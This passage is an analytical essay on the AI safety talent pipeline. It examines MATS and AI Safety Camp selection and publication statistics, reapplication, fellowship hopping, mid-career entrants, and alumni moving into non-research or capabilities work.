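MATS also sent mentors some applicants whom its central scoring would have removed. Its *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked 13 of the 118 people (11 per cent) whom a language model had matched to a particular group, and five of the 14 let through for very high coding scores. Mentors ranked 19 per cent of everyone who reached mentor review on the main track.

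These 132 people had something in their favour, so they do not represent everyone the scoring removed. It also removed another 892 applicants to the main track, who got no second chance and whom no mentor ranked. If mentors would have wanted even 3 per cent of them, that would be about 27 people, equal to a fifth of the offers MATS made.

A noisy selection process can miss most of the best applicants. As a rough calculation, if MATS's judgements explain a quarter of the variance in how well all 2,203 applicants would have performed, and judgements and performance both follow a bell curve, the 126 people it picked would include only about 32 of the 126 who would have performed best. They would include about 50 if its judgements explained half of the variance, which is possible because performance is easier to predict across the whole applicant pool than among fellows.

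MATS could still be choosing well. Under the first assumption, its fellows would be one standard deviation better on average than its applicants. Some of the people it missed would not have become researchers even if it had taken them. The calculation also depends on how talent is distributed. If only 150 applicants could do the work at all, MATS would find it easier to identify them, and there would be few others to lose. 80,000 Hours takes a similar view of applicants for jobs. At SPAR, by contrast, mentors often have more strong applicants than places, and the organisers say the difference between those accepted and rejected can be small.

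MATS's mentors gave fellows an average rating of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 in each of the four rounds before summer 2026, while the number of applications went up and down. The steady ratings could mean that MATS had plenty of good applicants even in rounds with fewer applications, or that mentors rate fellows against whatever standard they have become used to.

### What people do after a rejection

About 26 per cent of applicants to MATS for summer 2026 had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2 per cent of first-timers, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Returning applicants made up nearly half of those ranked (86 of 188), so counting every rejection as a permanent exit would overstate how many people drop out.

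On the main track, 49 per cent of all returning applicants reached mentor review, compared with 31 per cent of first-time applicants. Mentors then ranked 26 per cent of the returning applicants who got that far and 15 per cent of the first-timers who did. The analyst attributed most of the gap to the earlier stages, but by these figures slightly more than half of it came from the mentors' choices.

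MATS encourages people to reapply and says it routinely accepts candidates who have applied numerous times. But repeat applicants' higher success rate does not show that reapplying improves a person's chances, because strong applicants may be more likely to return. If 100 of 1,000 first-time applicants each had a 40 per cent chance of being ranked and the other 900 each had a 2.4 per cent chance, mentors would rank about 62 of them, or 6.2 per cent. If three-quarters of the stronger applicants who were not ranked and a tenth of the others who were not ranked then reapplied with the same chances as before, mentors would rank about 15 per cent of those returning.

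Some returning applicants must also have improved, perhaps by publishing something, taking another course or learning how to fill in the form. The records cannot separate these explanations because MATS asked only whether a person had applied before, not when or how far they got.

It is harder to tell how many rejected applicants give up. The four previous rounds had about 4,800 completed applications, of which perhaps 400 led to a place. In summer 2026, 567 people returned, or roughly one for every eight of the other 4,400 applications. The share of rejected people who returned was probably higher, because some had applied several times. Those who did not return had not necessarily left the field, since many may have joined another programme, found a job or decided to wait a year.

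#### Discouragement

No programme appears to have published a follow-up of the people it rejected. The closest evidence is *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), an EA Forum post whose author collected rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all advised people to reapply, and nearly half recommended BlueDot. The author, who had received several such letters, described them as extremely discouraging and thought they could lead people to leave AI safety entirely. Advice to take an introductory course can be especially frustrating for someone who has already taken it.

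Many organisations send every rejected applicant the same letter, even those who narrowly missed a place. But Lateral Workshop tells its top rejected applicants how close they came, and ML4Good, which runs introductory bootcamps, has seven versions of its letter. MATS sent one third-stage applicant long, personal feedback on their work test, much of it generated by a language model. Better letters might keep more people in the field, but the post contains no data on what applicants did after receiving either kind of letter. BlueDot's randomised test of feedback on project proposals found no clear benefit, which is a reason not to assume that better letters would help.

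Applying can also take a lot of time. Besides the 17 hours on forms, yeedrag spent two hours on MATS's coding test and three on a work test, 22 hours in all, and did not get a place. One mentor's group sets applicants a test that takes about 12 hours of research. A person with a full-time job cannot do this for many programmes in one season, so people who have more free time get more chances.

Low acceptance rates may also deter people from applying. Pivotal worries that highly promising candidates see the 3.5 per cent figure and decide not to apply, so its guide includes a calculator to help them decide. In one example, an undergraduate whose time is worth £20 an hour spends four hours on the form and has a 2 per cent chance of a place. The stipend is £4,500 more than they would otherwise earn, which makes the application worth about £90 in money alone, slightly more than the £80 of time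 it costs. Pivotal's version also counts £8,000 for the experience and for contributing to the field.

One reader replied that the calculation understates the downsides of applying. Many people already make as many applications as they have energy for, so each one replaces another that might have a better chance, and repeated rejections wear people down. The reader also suspected that a few applicants are likely to get in and most have almost no chance. If so, the average acceptance rate is a poor guide for either group. Programmes' records cannot show how many capable people this rate puts off, because those people never apply.

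## From a supervised project to a publication

Most people who get into a research programme stay to the end. MATS lost nobody during its 2024 extension phase. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, ran an online programme with no budget in August 2025 and kept 99 of its 142 participants to the end. But many of those who finish never publish. The best figures on how many publish come from AI Safety Camp and MATS.

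### AI Safety Camp and the 101 people Arb traced

AI Safety Camp's organisers paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 to assess the camp's impact. Holton and Yagudin tried to estimate how many of the participants who became researchers would not have joined the field without the camp. Yagudin and another Arb director had attended the camp and had friends in its community. Holton investigated independently, although Arb invited both directors and the camp's organisers to comment before publication.

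Arb looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. All three camps took place online, and enough time had passed for later publications to appear. Arb counted participants as new authors only if they had published something that didn't come from their camp project or any follow-on work.

Twenty-one of the 101 had no publication on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards. Holton and Yagudin then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight who had plausibly changed course towards AI safety after attending.

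Arb also sent a survey to participants from every camp, and 24 of 249 replied, about 10 per cent. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking.

| Estimate | People | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Called the camp pivotal, as a share of all participants | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |
| First publication and a plausible change of course | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
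| Called the camp pivotal, as a share of those who replied | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| First publication after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |

The highest estimate, 20.8 per cent, is 13 times the lowest, 1.6 per cent. The lowest holds if the camp was pivotal for none of the 225 people who did not reply, and the 16.7 per cent estimate holds if it was pivotal for them as often as for those who did. If it was pivotal for them half as often, the rate would be about 9 per cent. The highest estimate includes every new author, even those who would have published without the camp.

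The 7.9 per cent figure depends on Arb's rule about earlier experience, which could make it too low or too high. An experienced machine-learning researcher may have needed the camp to move into AI safety, and a beginner who applied may already have been on the way into the field.

Holton and Yagudin considered 7.9 per cent the most reasonable figure and gave a 70 per cent probability to a range of 5 to 10 per cent, which they also used to estimate the cost of each new researcher. That probability is too high. With eight cases among 101 people, chance alone gives a 70 per cent interval of about 5 to 11 per cent, before allowing for doubt about whether the camp caused the eight to change course. The study did not include a comparison with rejected applicants, which would have reduced that doubt.

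The denominator of the 20.8 per cent also includes people who had already published and so could not have a first publication. By the time of the study, 48 of the 101 had a publication on AI or AI safety. If the 27 of them who were not new authors had all published before the camp, the rate among the remaining 74 people would be 28 per cent. Including posts on LessWrong and similar work makes a larger difference. When Arb counted these, 67 of the 101 had written something about AI or AI safety.

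Holton had expected that nearly everyone would have been heading into AI safety without the camp, and was surprised to find several clear exceptions. Some careers are hard to credit to one programme, though. One former participant said in reply to the study that they had left a job, spent four months on a camp project, gone through MATS and its extension, and then worked independently on a grant. The camp and MATS could both count this person as a success.

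In another reply, Kidd argued that much of MATS's value comes from speeding up the progress of people who might have become researchers anyway. Counting only people who would not have become researchers without MATS would miss this benefit.

### Publications by MATS fellows

MATS numbers its rounds and adds ".1" for the extension. For example, its retrospective on the extension from April to July 2024 uses the name "MATS 5.1". MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, from the May 2026 working analysis, lists each fellow under the latest phase they attended, so someone listed under 6.0 left after the main programme and someone under 6.1 stayed for the extension. The analysis also reports citations, which suggests that it counts papers and preprints rather than forum posts.

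| Round | Published, left after main programme | Published, stayed for extension | Published, all fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 65% |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 76% |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 77% |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 59% |
| 9 (winter 2025–26) | 12 of 87 (14%) | none listed yet | 14% |

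#### How much the extension helps

In rounds 5 to 8, fellows who stayed for the extension were more likely to have published than those who did not, by an average of about 20 percentage points. The gap was clearly larger than chance would produce only in round 6, but fellows who stayed were more likely to have published in all four rounds.

In 2024, MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied for its extension. It considered whether they had mentor endorsements and outside funding, and how good their research plans were. All three criteria favour people whose projects are already going well. In recent rounds, MATS has accepted about 80 per cent of extension applicants.

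This selection could produce the whole gap. Suppose 50 of 100 fellows have a 90 per cent chance of publishing and the other 50 have a 40 per cent chance, whether they stay or not. If 40 of the stronger group and 20 of the weaker group stay, 44 of those 60 will publish (73 per cent). Of the 40 who leave, 21 will publish (53 per cent). The gap is about 20 points, even though the extension had no effect.

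Fellows differ before they begin in ways that affect whether they publish. When a fellow who published was paired with one who did not, a model using only information from applications gave the one who published a higher score 72 to 78 per cent of the time. These figures are probably too high, because the analyst tested the model on the same fellows used to build it.

The extension probably has some effect too. Nearly all the 2024 extension fellows said they had stayed because their research had only begun to build momentum during the ten-week main programme. They used the extra months to finish experiments and write papers, and the deadline for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, fell during that time. MATS could measure the effect by comparing narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected applicants over several rounds.

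#### Why the newest round looks so poor

The 14 per cent for round 9 mostly reflects right-censoring. The analyst estimates that these fellows had about six months to publish, compared with about two years for round 6. The 87 also include everyone who would later stay for the extension, so the comparable figure is the 59 per cent for all round 8 fellows, not the 48 per cent for those who left.

The publication count for Round 8 is probably incomplete as well. All 98 fellows contributed to a poster session in August 2025, according to MATS (2025), but by May 2026 only 57 of the 96 fellows in the publication records had published. Some posters may have described work in progress, and some of that work will still become papers.

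Anthropic originally aimed for each of its fellows to write a paper as first or joint first author within six months. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that more than 80 per cent of the small first cohort produced research papers. In its latest call for applications, Anthropic says over 65 per cent of more than 200 fellows have published work from the fellowship.

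The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that later fellows did worse. Anthropic has shortened the programme from six months to four, and some of the 200 may have finished too recently to publish. "Published work" and "research papers" may also cover different ranges of outputs.

### The 2024 and 2025 alumni surveys

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46 per cent) replied, and 68 per cent of them had published alignment research during or since the programme. LessWrong posts were the most common type of publication, so this figure is not comparable with a count of papers.

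Only 46 per cent of alumni answered the survey, so its result could be heavily biased. The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 49 reported publishing. The true publication rate would be 31 per cent if none of the non-respondents had published, and 85 per cent if all of them had.

In the same survey, 78 per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could mean a small chance. Ten per cent said MATS had brought the publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

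MATS received 123 replies to a second survey in the third quarter of 2025 and broke down 106 of them by round. Its percentages imply that about 68 of those 106 people (64 per cent) had published since the programme and about 35 (33 per cent) had a paper at a top conference. The drop from 68 per cent in the first survey to 64 per cent does not show that publication rates fell, because the surveys covered different rounds and may have counted different kinds of work.

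The analyst treats the publication rate in the 2025 survey as an upper bound, because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer (MATS gives the same warning in its overview). Round 5 supports this, since all ten respondents had published, compared with 33 of the 51 fellows in the publication records. For rounds 6 and 7, however, the two rates are almost the same, at 74 per cent in the survey and 76 per cent in the records.

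For round 8, the survey figure is 36 per cent, much lower than the 59 per cent in the records. The survey took place soon after the main programme, while the records run to May 2026. Response bias raised the survey's rates, but right-censoring lowered them because later publications were not counted, so the survey is not a reliable upper bound on how many alumni will eventually publish.

### Counting papers instead of people

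Some programmes report how many papers they produced, which does not show how many participants became authors. Apart Research runs weekend hackathons and invites the most promising participants into longer programmes. By November 2025, more than 5,000 people had taken part in its hackathons and submitted 485 reports. It had also supported 105 fellows, who had 22 peer-reviewed publications between them. If no fellow appeared on more than one publication, the share who published would be 21 per cent with one fellow per publication and 84 per cent with four.

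Apart says it deliberately lets many people in and takes few through to the end, and it considers it useful to stop supporting weaker projects after a hackathon. If few hackathon projects become papers, that is therefore partly by design.

EleutherAI's summer programme led to at least four papers at conference workshops, which usually have lower standards for acceptance than the main conference. These four papers list 27 authors. Even if all 27 were participants rather than mentors, they would make up only 19 per cent of the 142 people accepted. EleutherAI says this was the first publication for most of the participants involved. The programme covered AI research in general, and the papers include work on piano music and audio compression, so not all of them count as AI safety research.

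### What stops a project from becoming a paper

If mentors are right, lack of ability is not usually why fellows don't publish. In the winter 2023–24 round, MATS mentors judged that 77 per cent of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference. More than two years later, only 65 per cent of the fellows on record from that round had published anything. According to MATS, over 60 per cent of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to their careers at the end of the programme.

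Nobody seems to have measured how often each obstacle stops a project. Holton and Yagudin left it to future research to explain why some camp participants did not continue. Most of the evidence comes from organisers' retrospectives and individual accounts.

#### Too little time

In the LessWrong post *Do not try to write your first research publication as a…*, a facilitator on BlueDot's technical course estimated that a typical four-author NeurIPS paper takes three authors 15 to 20 hours a week each for about four months, plus two to five hours a week from a senior scientist. The total is roughly 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. The estimate may now be too high for projects in which AI does most of the coding.

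MATS's current 12-week programme gives a fellow about 480 hours. In 2024, the programme's ten weeks plus a four-month extension came to about 1,100 hours. A SPAR participant works between 65 and 260 hours over three months, so even a team of three or four would often fall short of the estimate.

The pattern at other programmes is similar. EleutherAI's authors often kept working for several months after the programme ended. Of the six teams from one of AI Safety Camp's four-month virtual camps, some had published a paper or post and most were still working when the organisation described them. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from fields such as biology and physics into AI safety for three months, reported that several projects from its 2024 round were still heading for publication after it ended. Its organisers thought choosing more senior fellows had led to more complete research, so experience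 may partly make up for a short programme.

#### No result to publish

*Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes a small programme in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to pursue goals. Its four fellows wrote several LessWrong posts in three months but no papers. The organiser said this was because they did not think the group had any results yet. The fellows had spent most of the time learning the subject, as participants had in the organiser's earlier AI Safety Camp project.

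The organiser thought that experimental projects are easier to publish on this timescale. A team can train a small model, run an experiment and write a coherent paper even if the result is not what it expected. A mathematical project may end with nothing to report. This could make experimental programmes look more successful than theoretical ones when their participants are equally able.

The Dovetail fellows worked about 1,000 hours in total, which by the BlueDot facilitator's estimate is enough for one conference paper. But each fellow had a different project, and the organiser later thought that some would have been equally happy working together.

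Reviewers do not seem able to predict which projects will succeed. MATS fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers score it. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found correlations of +0.08, −0.03 and +0.04 between these scores and whether fellows from rounds 7, 8 and 9 had published. The round 9 figure is weak evidence, because few fellows from that round had had time to publish. The other two suggest that screening plans more strictly would not prevent many failed projects.

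#### Less help from mentors

Mentors usually spend less time with fellows during the MATS extension, when fellows are trying to turn their results into papers. Former fellows advised newcomers to plan for a mentor's absence. Research managers, the MATS staff who help fellows organise their projects, became more useful in this phase. Some fellows also felt isolated, and nearly half worked remotely.

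Weak connections between researchers can waste time. In an example from MATS, new fellows were extending a former fellow's project without having met that person, and an early introduction could have saved them several weeks.

A mentor can also prevent a publication. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes how its author arrived at MATS to find that the mentor's projects were not ready. While they waited, the author and another fellow spent a day or two testing whether asking GPT-3 to reason step by step made it better at deception. It did, but the mentor asked them not to publish in case the result helped people build more capable models. The author disagreed but complied, and took less initiative afterwards.

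The author also blamed their own choices. They had applied to many mentors without a clear idea of what they wanted to study, and then spent time on advanced mathematics instead of using their strengths as a software engineer. After leaving, they applied again to work on interpretability. In a two-week trial project, a faster teammate did most of the work and suggested that the two continue separately. Alone, the author did not know what to do next and gave up. This is one person's experience, but it fits the BlueDot facilitator's view that beginners working alone tend to get stuck and abandon projects.

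#### Money and computing

Fellows on the 2024 MATS extension generally needed a grant from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and small projects. In the same period, Kidd wrote that 63 per cent of past fellows had applied for funding to continue for at least four months, and that 85 per cent of those applications had succeeded. About 54 per cent of past fellows therefore received this funding. Lack of funding did not stop most applicants, although some fellows may not have applied because they expected a refusal. MATS now offers a funded extension.

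Computing costs vary widely between projects. Anthropic provides about $15,000 a month for computing. Apart estimates that taking one fellow from a proposal to a conference paper requires about $5,000 in donations and more than $5,000 of free computing from its partners. A fellow who leaves before finishing an experiment may lose access to the computing it needs. In a survey near the end of the MATS extension, between 30 and 50 per cent of the 16 respondents mentioned worries about funding and stability, including the cost of computing.

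#### Writing up

Dovetail's organiser concluded that writing ability is largely independent of research ability. Participants can therefore produce sound results that they struggle to explain. The organiser had encouraged fellows to write explanations of other people's work, partly as practice, while accepting that this might take time from original research.

Some people finish the research but choose not to write a paper. According to the Dovetail retrospective, AI safety researchers associated with LessWrong are especially unlikely to submit their results to academic venues, which the organiser considers mostly a mistake. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey feared that a write-up would get some upvotes on LessWrong and then disappear. Counting only peer-reviewed papers would class a finished project as a failure if its results were reported only on a forum.

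The choice makes a large difference to reported publication rates. MATS says that about 75 per cent of the 2024 extension fellows published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. It says in one place that conferences accepted work from 57 per cent of those who published, which would be 43 per cent of all fellows, and in another that 57 per cent of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper.

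### Continuing to publish

Someone with a first paper has contributed to a finished project but may not be able to choose and lead the next one. After leaving the trial project, the writer of the first-year account joined another researcher's interpretability project. The other researcher did almost all the analysis, while the writer helped with engineering and made or improved many of the figures. The final post listed both as authors, but the writer had learned from the work that interpretability research did not suit them.

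Kidd thinks the field is mainly short of people who can define and lead a good project. Some former MATS fellows have credited AI Safety Camp and SPAR with helping them learn to do this, so these programmes may contribute partly through the people who lead their projects.

The nearest data on continued authorship is the median number of publications per MATS fellow, which includes people with none.

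| Round | Left after main programme | Stayed for extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | none listed yet |

These medians put limits on how many fellows published more than once. In round 5, whose fellows had the longest time to publish, 33 of the 51 had at least one publication and at most 24 had a second, so at least nine of the 33, more than a quarter, had published only once. In round 6, by contrast, at least 17 of the 33 fellows who stayed for the extension had three or more publications.

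A fellow can have several publications without having kept doing research. They might have co-authored three papers that all came out of the same mentor's group within a year. To measure how many fellows continued, MATS would need to record when each project began and count the people who published work they had started after leaving the programme.

Arb's study of AI Safety Camp comes closer to this, because it excluded the camp project and its follow-ups when it counted 21 new authors. That exclusion is one reason Arb's 21 per cent looks so low beside MATS's rates, along with MATS's much greater selectivity and longer hours. Arb did not report how many of those 21 authors published again.

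People also need an income to continue. About five months after the 2024 MATS extension, 18 people answered a follow-up. Six were doing independent research, four were pursuing PhDs and three were unemployed. A PhD student has several years to write more papers, whereas an independent researcher may have to apply for another grant within months. One respondent to the 2024 alumni survey had applied for suitable AI safety jobs for years and now found working on short-term grants "too stressful".

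## Late entrants and people who move to other roles

In practice, people join the route into AI safety halfway, repeat parts of it, or take them out of order. One example is a mid-career grantmaker who commented under *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a 2026 EA Forum post that lists suspected leaks. The grantmaker had been vaguely aware of AI safety for years but became serious about it only after seeing a Coefficient Giving job advert on LinkedIn. A former classmate who worked there encouraged them to apply and sent them some reading. They took their first BlueDot course only after Coefficient Giving turned them down.

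### Fellowships before and after

In *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Christopher Clay tested how common such irregular paths are by going through the profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes that should lead directly to a job. The programmes were MATS, Pivotal, Apart, PIBBSS, ERA, three governance programmes (GovAI, IAPS and Talos) and Tarbell, which trains journalists.

Of the 647 people, 80 (12.4 per cent) had done another fellowship before and 72 (11.1 per cent) did one afterwards. In total, 139 had done at least one other fellowship, so at least 13 did one both before and after. The table covers the programmes with more than 50 profiles.

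| Programme | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |

ERA's fellows were about twice as likely to do another fellowship after ERA as before it, and for MATS the pattern was the reverse. But about 85 per cent of the MATS fellows listed no earlier fellowship.

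The strongest links on the technical side were between MATS and three programmes that newcomers often try first: SPAR (13 people), AI Safety Camp (9) and ARENA (7). Even if all 13 people linked to SPAR went there before MATS, they would make up only 6 per cent of the MATS profiles. On the governance side, GovAI had 13 links with ERA, 9 with IAPS and 7 with Talos.

Clay counted nine links between IAPS and GovAI, but only four of the 12 people whose profiles came from IAPS had done any other fellowship. Clay may have listed some people who did both under GovAI alone, which could explain the mismatch.

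The profiles are also incomplete. Clay found only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and estimated that they were a third to a half of all alumni. A commenter noted that MATS claimed 446 alumni while Clay had found 218, and suspected that people who had left the field were less likely to list MATS. Clay also warned that fellows often omit the less competitive programmes, which would make the 12.4 per cent too low. Even if they had left out half of their earlier fellowships, the true figure would be only about 25 per cent. The 11.1 per cent is probably too low as well, because some of the 647 were still on their fellowship and had not had time to do another.

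Clay concluded that fellowships mostly recruit people from outside the "standard fellowship stream". That seems right, but it doesn't mean that most fellows are late entrants, because Clay counted only fellowships. Someone with no earlier fellowship may have taken a BlueDot course, run a university group or read LessWrong for five years. To find out how many fellows skipped the early stages, programmes would have to ask them.

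Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows did another fellowship, and the EA Forum overview lists "fellowship hopping" among its leaks. Several readers were less worried. One compared repeat fellowships to doing several internships before graduating, and said that about 10 per cent of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. Another argued that a fellowship in effect provides mentoring and money for a career change, which takes some people three months and others six. Some fellows may return mainly for the money, and a research grant might suit them better. Clay's data doesn't record what people produced in their second fellowship, so it can't distinguish these cases.

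### Who arrives from other careers

ARENA is one of the few programmes to publish what its participants were doing when they joined. The 26 people who finished its eighth course, in June 2026, included:

- eight from AI safety jobs or fellowships
- eight doctoral students
- two undergraduate or master's students
- one software engineer
- one cybersecurity practitioner
- six in other occupations

Earlier ARENA courses drew more heavily on mid-career software engineers. On this course, twelve participants had a doctorate or were working towards one, in subjects including epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. ARENA attributes the change to people wanting to leave academia for AI safety, though it may partly reflect which of its 571 applicants ARENA chose.

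Few of these people were probably new to AI safety, because ARENA advertises mainly through AI safety channels and the 80,000 Hours job board to attract applicants who already know something about the field. Its participants are late entrants to technical AI safety work, but they may have started reading about the subject earlier. Some of the eight with AI safety experience had just finished another programme or fellowship, so they were taking a training course after the stage it is meant to prepare people for.

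A neuroscientist or physicist who already knows how to run a study and write it up may only need to learn the new subject. Such late entrants are few, but they could have a disproportionate effect because the field is short of supervisors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that the shortage of experienced researchers makes organisations choose juniors who need little supervision. One experienced late entrant who can mentor three juniors might therefore add more new authors than another beginner would.

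### Why the change is hard in mid-career

Enisa Ismaili, a former technology manager, is helping to launch GenerAISts, a project on the shortage of generalists in AI safety. The project's first study, *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, drew on interviews with eight organisations and found that people mostly got generalist jobs through personal connections. For a follow-up, the interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who had entered the field or were trying to, and to seven people who lead or recruit for organisations in it.

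Thirteen interviewees, with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law, policy and operations, called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to attempt it.

Nine candidates said they could not tell what evidence of their suitability employers wanted. Five people involved in hiring described checking applicants' values with questions that instead tested familiarity with the community, such as which events they had attended. One candidate with ten years in product development was advised to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what to build. In a comment on the article, a public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience wrote that several people had called former government employees too rigid for AI safety.

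Hiring could also be very slow. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months, including eight hours of work tests, for a job managing a small team.

Entry-level work is also often unpaid or badly paid, and three interviewees who could afford to take it knew others who could not. A commenter under *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* suspected that the system selects people who can afford long periods of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of the commenter's career mentors was leaving the field because they had family obligations and needed an income.

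Seven of the professionals felt that carrying on was no longer sustainable. Five had put their energy into their own projects, including new companies and consultancies, and three more were considering it. Someone who starts a consultancy after a string of rejections may still be working on AI safety, but will not appear in any employer's headcount or programme's alumni list.

Most of the interviewees had volunteered after reading the first article, and people with a frustrating story were probably more likely to volunteer. The interviewers also did not separate those who had succeeded from those still trying. So "seven of 18" is not an estimate of how many mid-career entrants give up. A careers service could produce a reasonable estimate by following up the people it advises. Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* draws on over 400 sessions with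 more than 200 mid-career and senior professionals, a large enough group for this.

Employers reported mixed experiences with these applicants. One received 670 applications for one post. Another regularly found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to go forward. But a third found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Giving more weight to years of experience would not necessarily help employers choose better people.

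The interviews provide little evidence about writing research, because many of these professionals wanted jobs in operations, policy or communications. Their difficulties may not apply to a physicist whose publications are evidence of ability that a research programme can easily assess.

### Leaving the research route

Programmes report how many alumni still work on AI safety, but seldom how many still do research. MATS says about 80 per cent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10 per cent have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Clay also found that 80 per cent of alumni across all nine fellowships work in the field, mostly at non-profit organisations. Both figures would include a former fellow who now runs events or advises a government.

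Clay's figure is rough because AI tools extracted the data and Clay judged who worked in AI safety without a formal definition. Żurek doubts that the true rate for all such fellowships is much above 80 per cent and sees several reasons why it could be lower, especially for short or remote programmes. The missing profiles could make a large difference. If Clay found 40 per cent of alumni and only half of the rest were still in the field, the overall rate would be 62 per cent.

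The field has more non-research work to move into than it used to. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that full-time technical posts grew from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, while full-time non-technical posts grew from about 100 to about 500. On these estimates, 400 of the 700 extra posts were non-technical. However, non-technical work includes governance research, and the estimates do not show where the people in these posts came from.

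#### Work on AI capabilities

Some people leave safety research for capabilities work, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. Of the 72 MATS alumni who responded to the 2024 survey, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in alignment or control, 29 per cent did alignment research independently, and one person (1.4 per cent) worked on capabilities.

Someone at MATS later wrote in a forum discussion that, in its longer-term career data, eight alumni were employed in safety for every one in capabilities. The survey results give a ratio of about 35 to one, but they include only one person in capabilities, so chance alone could explain the difference. Alumni who had gone into capabilities may also have been less willing to answer a survey from a safety programme.

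Clay estimated that 4.5 per cent of the fellows in the dataset, about 30 people, worked at leading AI companies but not on teams explicitly devoted to safety. Some of them may have been in policy, security or communications rather than capabilities.

People may find it hard to classify even their own work. Three MATS alumni eventually chose "capabilities" in the survey, two of them too late to be included in the published percentages. According to MATS, one described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" and another worked on Anthropic's pretraining team. The third was at a start-up incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety. MATS's later survey, from 2025, doesn't separate safety work from capabilities work because its categories overlap. Among alumni whose latest phase was the extension of round 8, MATS lists 94 per cent at AI safety organisations and 100 per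 cent at leading AI companies.

#### Which moves are losses

When a good researcher becomes a good policy adviser, they stop adding to the count of authored research, but the move may not be a loss to AI safety. That depends on how well they do each job and how easily someone else could have done it, and none of the alumni surveys measures either factor.

Leaving for capabilities work could be worse than an ordinary departure, since the person may help bring dangerous systems closer. One participant in the forum discussion suggested that if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all founded because of efforts to recruit people worried about AI, those efforts had probably done more harm than good so far. Another replied that they should then also get credit for the movement that takes the risks seriously.

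Another argument concerns the ratio of people working on capabilities to people working on safety. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme sends 500 people into each. The ratio falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. This calculation is useful only if the ratio is what matters. If the danger depends on how quickly capabilities advance, the extra 500 could still do harm, although they would add only 5 per cent to the capabilities workforce.

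### Clay's case against research-centred programmes

In a separate essay, Clay argued that research programmes shape the whole field, including the parts that do no research. Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for non-researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2 per cent of applicants. Yet in a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, the skills most in demand were leadership, policy expertise and media engagement.

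Clay expected three effects. First, programmes filter out people who are good but not exceptional at research and might be outstanding at something else. For example, someone better than 94 per cent of people at research could miss a fellowship while being in the top 1 per cent at advocacy. Second, newcomers see research fellowships as the approved way in, so they keep applying for them instead of looking for other work. Third, employers treat a fellowship as proof of commitment, which gives former researchers an advantage even for management jobs.

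The essay drew on about 30 hours of research, conversations with people in the field, and Clay's six months of unsuccessful applications after a fellowship for school students. Clay had only low to medium confidence in the argument about filtering.

Commenters mostly agreed that non-researchers needed more ways in, but some disputed the reasoning. An experienced recruiter objected that leadership and policy expertise are not the same as management and communications, and that the field already puts considerable effort into training policy staff. Clay had imagined a former MATS fellow and a manager with an MBA competing for a management post. The recruiter would choose the fellow, because a researcher can learn to manage people but the manager could not learn enough of the technical side to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed, having once taught mathematics to non-technical staff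 at an effective altruism organisation and seen them all drop out.

These replies are strongest for managers of technical teams and weaker for people who run events or handle the press, who may need to understand the field but not to judge experiments.

Another reader suggested that there are so few programmes for operations staff because poor operations work can damage the organisation, while a weak research project usually wastes only a mentor's time. Clay had heard the same from employers. This suggests that the imbalance is partly due to the work itself, and that copying the research fellowship may not fix it.

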